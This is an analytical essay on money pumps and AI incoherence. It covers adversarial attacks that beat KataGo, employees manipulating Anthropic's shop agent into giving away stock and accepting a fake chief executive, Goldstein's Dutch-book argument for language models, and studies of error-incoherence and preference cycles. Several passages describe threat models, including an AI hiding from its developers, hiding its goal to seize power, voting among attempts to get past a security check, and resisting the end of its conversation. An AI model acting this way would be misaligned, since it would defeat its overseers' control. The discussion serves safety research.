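Economists have long used money pumps to argue that people don't have certain preferences. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two versions of the argument. The first is that people with such preferences would go bankrupt and so would not matter much to the economy. The second is that we rarely see people making trades that impoverish them, so the preferences must be rare too. The first is close to the argument that an incoherent AI would defeat itself.

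Both versions leave out the protection that competition can give. Laibson imagines someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because she believes eating one will save her life. She will still get it at the ordinary price, because shops charge everyone the same. But if she believes only apples from one farm will save her, and the farmer knows this, he can charge her a fortune.

Laibson also gives a numerical example. A consumer has three units to consume on the first day, two on the second and one on the third. Each day, she gives later days half as much weight as the present one. On the first day, she wants to divide what is left for the other two days equally. On the second day, she wants twice as much for that day as for the third, a change she didn't foresee.

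A trader with no competitors can profit each time she changes her mind. Traders who have to compete for her business offer better terms.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader: after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader: after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competing traders: after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
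| Competing traders: after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The single trader takes about 5.5% of the total, leaving her with less for every day than she had at the start. When traders compete, she changes her plan and then changes it back, but loses nothing. A consumer who foresaw that she would change her mind would be safe even from the single trader.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if her preferences are unusual and she is wrong about what she will do later. They assume that the value she gets from consumption on one day doesn't depend on what she consumes on another. In an earlier version with the same title, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading has costs, such losses are plausible only for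 people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

The theorem concerns preferences that change over time, like those of Carlsmith's gym-goer. An agent with cyclic preferences at a single moment might get less protection. Competition between brokers could reduce their commissions almost to nothing, but an agent that kept moving its work between data centres would still lose two hours at every move.

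Competition also doesn't stop people from making themselves worse off. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5 units on the first day, 2 on the second and 1.5 on the third. After trading in a competitive market, she has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything from her. But on each day, she is worse off by her own standards than if she had never traded. An AI system could fail in the same way if it used up computing power in January that it needed in March.

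Sellers can also profit from customers who overlook part of what they will pay. Laibson describes a $29.99 printer that would use $2,400 worth of ink over four years, and cites a finding that only 3% of buyers knew the price of ink per page when they bought their printer. He argues that competition may not get rid of these hidden charges. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run, and half of its customers carelessly run up $60 each in hidden fees. Competing banks will then charge $70 for the account. Careless customers pay $130, while careful ones pay $70 and perhaps go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the fees.

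An honest bank that charged a flat $100 would struggle to attract either group. Careful customers would stay with their current bank, where their accounts cost them only $80. If the honest bank told careless customers about the hidden fees, those customers could also stay and learn to avoid the fees. An AI system that was bad at reading contracts could lose money to such fees for years, even if its preferences were perfectly consistent.

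*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses records of households' food purchases to calculate a money pump index, which estimates how much money a trader could take from a shopper whose choices are inconsistent.

A made-up example shows how such losses arise. In the first week, apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a household buys one apple and four oranges for $9. In the second week the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and one orange, again for $9. Each week, it could have bought the other week's basket for $6. A trader who bought each basket for $6, stored it, and sold it to the household for $9 would make $6 on sales of $18. The household could have kept that $6 by buying and storing the fruit itself.

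The actual purchases contained many inconsistencies, but a trader could have made little money from most of them. In *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), an earlier version of the 2011 paper, Echenique and colleagues concluded that most households deviate from rationality, but only slightly. In the later version, once they allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational.

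This is evidence that an agent can often be inconsistent without having much to lose. But the households in the study lived in the American Midwest in the early 1990s and were buying food, which they had a lot of practice at. They might have done worse at choosing pensions. The index also measures how much a trader could take from them, which is likely to be more than anyone did take, because few people store groceries to resell to other households.

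This kind of vulnerability can be hard to measure. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, show that the average and median values of the index are hard to compute for large datasets. But a swindler wouldn't need these values, because one profitable cycle would be enough. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) proposes measures that don't involve a swindler, such as the utility a consumer loses by buying inefficiently.

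### Are inconsistent people poorer?

People who are slightly inconsistent in the supermarket could be more inconsistent in other decisions. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) asked Dutch adults to repeatedly divide money between risky options. People who chose more consistently tended to have more household wealth.

That less consistent people had less money on average fits the idea that inconsistency costs people money, but doesn't prove it. Careful people might both choose more consistently and save more. Wealth could also make consistency easier, since people who worry about the rent have less attention to spare for an experiment. And the less consistent people had evidently not lost all their money.

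Mistakes might be more costly in financial markets, because traders with better judgement can bet against the people who make them. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that if people are equally patient and can trade on every possible event, those with accurate beliefs will eventually hold nearly all the wealth. If people can't trade on some events, those with mistaken beliefs may keep a share of it.

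*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that traders who are too optimistic can even earn higher average returns than rational ones, because they take more risk. Suppose a cautious trader earns a safe 2% a year, while a reckless one puts everything into an asset that is equally likely to rise by 40% or fall by 30% in a year. The reckless trader's average return is 5% a year.

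But a group's average wealth can differ greatly from a typical member's. After 20 years, the cautious trader will have about 1.5 times as much money as at the start. A large group of reckless traders will have, on average, about 2.7 times their starting money, yet a typical member, with ten good years and ten bad ones, will have lost about 18%. About 6% of the group will have had at least 14 good years and will have at least 13 times their starting money. When we estimate the danger from a large number of AI systems, the few most successful ones might matter more than the typical one.

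These traders may still be coherent, since someone can have a false belief about shares and still have complete and transitive preferences. But the models show that markets don't reliably ruin agents that make systematic mistakes. It would be surprising if markets reliably ruined agents with cyclic preferences, which may never meet anyone able to exploit them.

### From people to AI

AI systems can trade much faster than people. A shopper who paid 1% of her wealth each week for a pointless swap would still have 59% of it after a year, and would have plenty of time to notice the problem. A program could make the same 52 swaps in less than a second. The small losses of Midwestern households therefore don't guarantee that an AI system's losses would be small, though its owner could limit how often it traded.

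A trader who loses all his money has to stop trading, but an AI system spending its owner's money can continue as long as the owner pays. The owner might also turn it off after a small loss that a human trader would have survived. If developers keep and copy the systems that make the most money, they may copy some that were reckless but lucky.

The protection that Laibson and Yariv describe depends on having several sellers to choose from. An AI system that openly buys paper or computing power for a company will have it. A system hiding from its developers might find only one supplier willing to rent servers to an anonymous customer, and would then be in much the same position as the woman who needs one farmer's apples.

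The trades themselves might also be a bigger risk to such a system than the fees. A thousand trips a day around a cycle of three options cost it only $30, but they add 3,000 payments to its bank statement, which someone could notice.

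## How AI systems have been exploited in practice

People have exploited flaws in several real AI systems, and some of these attacks worked almost every time. But hardly any of the attacks resembled a money pump. The systems mostly lost because they lacked some skill or were gullible, meaning that they believed or obliged people they should have turned away.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it.

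This attacker learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict its opponent's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not inspect the network's internals. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

The first attacker lured KataGo into passing too early, which let the game end while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its test games.

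They then repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but not enough to prevent the loss.

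| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games the attacker wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes it more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo consistently aims to win, but it is bad at judging whether a ring of stones is safe. The circle of results therefore comes from a lack of skill, not from cyclic preferences. A money pump, by contrast, could work on an agent that judged every position correctly.

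Other Go programs share the weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

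### Repairs that new attackers got past

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo won all 50 test games against the old attacker while examining only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

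In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which by then included more practice positions. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The third was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

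| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other attackers in the table used variations on the ring. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to defend against one often lost to the next.

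The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks to practise against took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. They think a Go program might become fully secure if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks.

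### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

An AI system that runs a business can lose real money, unlike one that plays Go. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had already built a simulated version called Vending-Bench, and its staff restocked the real shelves. The model had instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, set the prices and chatted with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

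Instead, the model lost money. An employee asked as a joke for a tungsten cube, a small block of very heavy metal, and others soon wanted one too. The model bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the sharpest fall in the shop's value. It also gave discount codes to people who pestered it, and gave away goods including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Yet when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

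The shopkeeper sold a cube for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking them up. The loss resembles a money pump, but it came from a lack of skill, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences could make such a loss even if it knew every price. The discounts and gifts showed something closer to gullibility, and Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree.

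One episode did involve a kind of incoherence. A customer asked why the shop offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. After some discussion, the model announced it would get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Like Carlsmith's gym-goer, it failed to carry out a plan, and it lost money as a result, though nobody had led it through a cycle of trades.

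#### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the shop's second phase, describes a much better business. Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave the shopkeeper a system for tracking customers, a display of what each item in stock had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also told the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare.

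Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic says the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

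Employees kept finding new ways to exploit the agents. One proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed now. Neither agent knew that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and both were ready to sign until someone pointed it out. Another employee claimed, with no evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted to call the boss "Big Dawg". The shopkeeper was gullible enough to believe him, and soon announced that an employee named Mihir, who had suggested the name, was the elected chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to step in. Some employees also tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price, which would have let them resell the bars at a profit.

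It is hard to tell how much each change helped, because Anthropic kept adjusting the shop while its customers were getting tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic then let a new group of customers, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, test the setups from both phases, and they were more successful at exploiting the shopkeeper. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

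#### A shop on the high street

In 2026, Andon Labs opened a larger shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent based on Claude, and told it to run the business and manage two human employees. The shop sells snacks, candles and books, and its rent is $7,500 a month.

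bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that relays reporting by Bloomberg, put the shop's losses at about $13,000. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and had not scheduled enough staff for busy weekends. It calculated that the shop would need to earn about $500 a day to break even, and half of that would go on rent. Any new shop might lose $13,000 on such a lease, so the figure says little about exploitation.

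Luna also had trouble remembering its own decisions. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. Forgetting its own rules could seriously set back an agent's work on a long project, but no opponent took advantage of the lapse in this case.

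### Goldstein's money pump for language models

None of the people who tricked these systems were looking for cyclic preferences. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that they could find such preferences in any AI system that predicts the next word, as large language models (LLMs) do. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. It then outputs either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities.

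Suppose someone asks a model to choose between two actions at a time, starting a new conversation for each pair. The model's probabilities are spread over four rankings of the actions A, B and C.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, so a model that outputs the most likely answer will choose A over B. For the same reason, it will choose B over C, and C over A. A company board's majority votes can form the same kind of cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. A trader could charge the model a small fee each time it swaps one option for another it prefers.

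A model that draws its answers at random is even less consistent. In this example, it has a 22% chance of giving the same three answers and a 6% chance of giving the three that form the opposite cycle. Two rankings are enough to produce a cycle, because the model might use one ranking for its first two answers and the other for its third.

#### A set of bets that always loses

Goldstein makes a similar argument about probabilities. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model assigns some probability to each of three forecasts being right.

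| Model's confidence in the forecast | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If someone asks about each event separately and the model gives its most likely answer, it will give 30% for A and 40% for B, as in the top row. But it will also give 30% for "A or B", because the other two rows both contain that figure and have a combined weight of 60%.

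A bookmaker can exploit this with bets that each pay $100 if they win. He sells the model a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, then buys a bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The model is now down $40. If A or B happens, it collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither happens, no bet pays out, so the model loses $40 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

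A sensible person with the same doubts would average the three forecasts, weighting each by how much they trusted it. This gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly. Goldstein thinks training a larger model won't fix the problem, because the model will still be choosing likely words rather than valuable actions.

#### Escaping the pump

The argument assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with what the questions mean, and that the model remains uncertain about the answers. Goldstein expects training to encourage both, because a model that predicts text accurately has to allow for the different things people might write.

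The argument also depends on the conversations being separate. Within one conversation, the model can use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. If A and B can't both happen, and it has already given 30% for A and 40% for B, it can give 70% for "A or B". Goldstein therefore suggests that each conversation might contain its own agent, which could be coherent even though the underlying model is not.

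He suggests that if AI systems turned against humanity, people could drain their resources by repeatedly offering them the same trades. Shorter conversations might also be safer, because a model's preferences could become more stable during a long one. But an agent that existed only within one conversation might resist having it end, since the next agent could want something different.

The plan to drain a rogue system's resources seems easy to defeat. The system could keep a list of its past choices and read it before each trade, much as the shopkeeper's successors kept customer records. Goldstein says that knowing about the money pump would not in itself protect the system, because its outputs would still depend on word probabilities. But if the text it was reading included a warning about the pump, the system could become most likely to refuse.

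### Looking for pumps in real models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs a language model through a complete money pump and measures its losses. Instead, researchers have mostly measured how consistent models' choices are.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a strict standard called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models in the study violated this standard on every set of questions, by more than random noise could explain. But a model that chose A over C 75% of the time would also violate it, even though its usual choices would still rank A above B and B above C, with no cycle for a trader to exploit.

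A weaker standard requires only that the model choose A over C at least half the time. A violation would be a cycle like Goldstein's. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applied this standard to choices between gambles by ten versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models. It also tested whether each model's answers could be random draws from a set of consistent rankings. It found only a few violations of either standard, all by versions further trained to chat or follow instructions. The base versions, to which Goldstein's argument applies most directly, had none.

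This is some evidence that majority cycles are uncommon, at least among simple gambles and in these models. But a model that passed the second check could still be money-pumped. If it drew a new ranking for every trade, it could by chance pay for a series of trades that led back to the option it started with.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) asks a model to choose between pairs of resources, then asks whether it wants to change its preferences to remove a cycle. This tests Omohundro's prediction that agents would repair their own preferences, but only through what the model says about itself.

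*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tells models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, have equal value and that people have preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then choose between a lottery that pays either ten Tenits or ten Tanas and a safe payment, which can be as low as five Tenits. A model that took the five Tenits because it liked the currency would give up half the lottery's average value. If it also paid 12 Tanas for 11 Tenits and changed them back at the official one-to-one rate, it would lose one Tana each time.

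#### Pricing inconsistent forecasts

Inconsistency is easier to measure in forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures it by arbitrage, the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against inconsistent forecasts. Suppose a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning. A bookmaker could sell the model a bet on each result for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The model would pay $1.20 and get back $1 either way. The study scores forecasts with a logarithmic formula instead of cash bets, but the principle is the same.

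A program called ArbitrageForecaster uses the same calculation to remove the guaranteed profit by adjusting a model's answers to related questions. In the election example, it would change both answers to 50%.

One correction may not remove all the inconsistency. To correct a forecast that the party will not win, the program compares it with a forecast that the party will not "not win". This means the same as winning, but the model may give a different forecast for the odd wording. The program can repeat the correction on its own results, but if each round doubles the number of forecasts it needs, ten rounds will take 1,024 forecasts to answer one question. As Bales argued, an agent may have to accept some inconsistency because removing it takes too much work.

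### A restraint or a list of repairs

One could take these cases as a sign that people will be able to restrain powerful AI by exploiting its flaws. The Go attacks are the best evidence for this. KataGo was far better than any human, yet researchers found a way to beat it with about 14% of the computing power used to train it. Against the defended versions, two later attackers needed 6% or less, though another needed 26%. A developer who kept a copy of a dangerous AI system could search it for weaknesses in the same way.

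The attackers who beat KataGo at Go had advantages that people might not have against a rogue AI. They could play as many games as they liked, lose nearly all of them at first, and see who had won each one. KataGo didn't act outside the game or change its own network to escape. People might also start looking for a rogue AI's weaknesses too late. KataGo's weaknesses went unnoticed for about three years of public use, and a power-seeking system could gain a lot in that time if its opponents didn't know its flaw.

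The shop's history suggests that exploitation mainly shows developers what to fix. Customers begged for discounts, Anthropic changed the models and procedures, and the shop began to make money. The reporters showed that the shopkeeper still wasn't hard to trick, but the changes prevented many of its losses in everyday trading. Similarly, developers of Go programs could easily defend against any attack they knew about, but they struggled to fix the underlying weakness, so new attacks kept working.

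A flaw that developers know about is therefore unlikely to stay exploitable in its original form. Anyone hoping to use one to restrain a dangerous AI system would have to keep it secret, even from the people who could fix it, and thieves might still find it.

Gullibility is an especially poor restraint because anyone can exploit it. People could talk a dangerous system out of its money, but a criminal or another AI could use the same weakness to take control of the system. The AI shopkeeper that gave away snacks also accepted a new chief executive because of a made-up vote.

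## Do AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

Incoherence can protect people from powerful AI systems only if it lasts as the systems improve. Researchers have found that more capable models don't always make more consistent mistakes. But when studying preferences, they have mostly found that more capable models have fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Both findings could be right, since a person can know what they want and still make a different mistake each time they try to get it.

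### A survey of animals, people and machines

In an early attempt to compare intelligence with coherence, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew for a 2023 survey. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five then sorted the list by intelligence and six sorted it by coherence, with one person doing two of these jobs. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the entries. He asked each rater about only one quality so that nobody would think about how the two were related.

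He then averaged the rankings. Within each category (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entries that one group of raters considered more intelligent tended to be those the other group considered less coherent. Comparisons between categories were harder to interpret. Raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, but at least one rater had ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human simply because organisations consist of humans.

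The survey measured opinions, and the six coherence raters disagreed widely. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so, because people understand fewer of its actions. RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, thinks that if the survey shows anything interesting, it is that coherence as the raters judged it has nothing to do with an agent's ability to harm others.

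Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the trend might not last. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found organisations with a mission. He proposes that researchers treat it as a warning sign if AI systems become more coherent as they become more intelligent.

### Random and consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues measured AI models' errors instead of asking for opinions. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

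error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. In these terms,

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model only ever answers A or B. One way to score its error is to write each answer as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the rest, and take the squared distance between the model's list and the correct one. A wrong answer scores 2 and a right answer scores 0.

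| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In this example, error-incoherence always equals the model's chance of being right. The third model has the highest error-incoherence because its average answer is nearly correct, so almost all of its remaining error is variation. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a different formula, based on how far apart two sets of probabilities are, but they report similar patterns with squared distances.

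### Longer attempts, less consistent errors

The experiments took place in the summer of 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. The models answered science questions from a test called GPQA and general knowledge questions from one called MMLU. They also fixed bugs in real software, taken from a collection called SWE-bench, and answered questions about their own attitudes to things such as being switched off.

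Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On the science and general knowledge tests, researchers put one of ten sets of sample questions before the real one and ran three attempts with each set. The variance therefore included the models' reactions to the samples as well as chance. For the software bugs, they recorded which automatic tests the program passed after each attempt. They counted failing the same test every time as bias and failing a different test each time as variance.

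On all of these tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for this. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

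This comparison controls for how hard a question is, but not for how many answers a long argument could support. Suppose the obvious short argument about a physics problem leads to B, while longer arguments could plausibly lead to A, C or D. Longer attempts would then vary more no matter who was answering, and the extra variation would be due to the question rather than the model.

When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, however, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So an unusually long attempt may often be a sign that a model is already struggling, and the extra reasoning may not cause its answers to vary.

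### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Performance improved with size overall, and fastest on the hardest questions. But error-incoherence fell with size only on the easier questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, and the rise was noisy.

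The pattern was similar on the science questions and in two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest general knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted a model's error-incoherence better than model size did.

RobertM thinks the paper emphasised these results selectively. He points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general knowledge questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. David Johnston, a commenter, replied that the evidence was less clear than RobertM had first claimed, since Sonnet 4 was more consistent than OpenAI's models on some tasks and less consistent on others. Hägele and colleagues say in their revised summary that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is "inconsistent".

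#### A model trained to walk downhill

A clearer rise with size appeared in an artificial task, finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. The researchers had an ordinary program take small steps downhill from 20,000 starting points, then trained neural networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters to copy its steps. Each network then had to take 2,048 steps by itself from new starting points.

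Bias here is the distance from the lowest point to a network's average finishing point, and variance is how scattered its finishing points were. As networks got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

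RobertM objects that a small network fails to reach the bottom because it lacks the ability, not because it has a different goal. He therefore thinks the experiment provides almost no evidence about a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal. Johnston thinks the experiment is some evidence that models learn the right target first, though he isn't sure how good a test it is.

The experiment also measured a different sort of variation, which came from the different starting points. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a network would have taken the same path each time it started from the same point.

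### Averaging out random errors

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether averaging answers reduces variance. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged. For example, if a model has a bias² of 0.28 and a variance of 0.12, averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 0.03, the total error from 0.40 to 0.31, and the error-incoherence from 30% to about 10%.

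Random errors are less reassuring because an agent could remove many of them itself. Suppose an AI system has to choose between two ways of getting past a security check and has a 70% chance of choosing correctly. If it considers the choice 11 times and goes with the majority answer, its chance of being right rises to 92%, provided its errors are independent. Voting wouldn't help if it made the same mistake every time.

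An agent can combine or choose among several attempts only when it can rehearse the step. It can draft 11 versions of an email and send the best one, but if it tries 11 ways of breaking into a server, it can't undo the attempts that set off an alarm. Hägele and colleagues also consider averaging impractical for actions in the world.

### What a rising share can hide

Error-incoherence can go up while a model becomes more reliable in every way. Compare an older model with a newer one:

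| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 30% | 60% |
| Random error (variance) | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Systematic error (bias²) | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The newer model has twice the error-incoherence of the older one, but it makes half as much random error and a seventh as much systematic error. If each model's total error were its chance of failing at each step of a plan, the older model would have a 0.6% chance of completing ten steps in a row. The newer model would have a 35% chance, even though its errors are less consistent.

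RobertM notes that both a rock and a broken model that always gives the same answer are extremely coherent by this measure. Another commenter points out that varied behaviour can be a sign of skill. A good rock, paper, scissors player has to be unpredictable, but a test that compared their moves across games would count this as incoherence.

Another commenter thought the result about longer tasks was obvious. They argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect them to pursue a wrong goal more often, so mistakes will make up a larger share of the error. Someone who replied agreed that this was not very surprising, but thought it might be surprising if the share also rose with a model's size or intelligence.

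#### Would a hidden goal show up?

RobertM also complains that the paper assumes AI systems don't hide their goals. A system waiting for a chance to seize power might try to do well on every test. It would still make a few ordinary mistakes, which would look random and harmless.

Johnston gives the best argument that the measurements do bear on this. If a system is very good at getting what it wants but wants the wrong thing, it should go wrong in a consistent way. If it chose a new goal at random each day, it would keep undoing its own work and wouldn't seem very capable. So when a highly capable model makes varied errors, that is some evidence that it does not have a settled wrong goal. Johnston isn't sure how strong the evidence is, and he says a well-calibrated account of the paper would call it extremely weak.

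His argument works best for systems that act on their goals during the test, such as a model that has misunderstood its task. It is weaker for a model that hides its goal during the test.

#### A narrower name

The author who agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion also listed two other kinds of coherence that the experiments had not measured. One was how few errors a model makes, and the other was whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

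Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" when they revised their paper. In the original abstract, they wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised abstract, they wrote instead that the models' failures become more incoherent. They still predict that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, which is a broader claim than the new term suggests.

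Consistency within an attempt seems to matter more for takeover than consistency between attempts. An AI system might misunderstand an instruction and spend a month acting on the misunderstanding. If it ran again from the start, it might misunderstand something else. Its error-incoherence would be high, but a month of consistent work towards a bad goal could still do a lot of damage.

### Larger models and steadier preferences

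Research on preferences suggests the opposite. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and pooling the answers. They compared the models' capability using MMLU scores.

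One test of transitivity measured how likely a model's preferences were to form a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would form a cycle 25% of the time. Among the models tested, the probability fell sharply as capability increased, to below 1% for the largest models.

The largest models could still have had cycles. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a model with cycles in 0.5% of these triples would have more than 100,000 cycles. A trader needs only one cycle for a money pump, though most would involve outcomes that the trader couldn't supply.

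Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a utility function could describe the models' choices. They gave each outcome an average utility and a spread, fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices, and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires.

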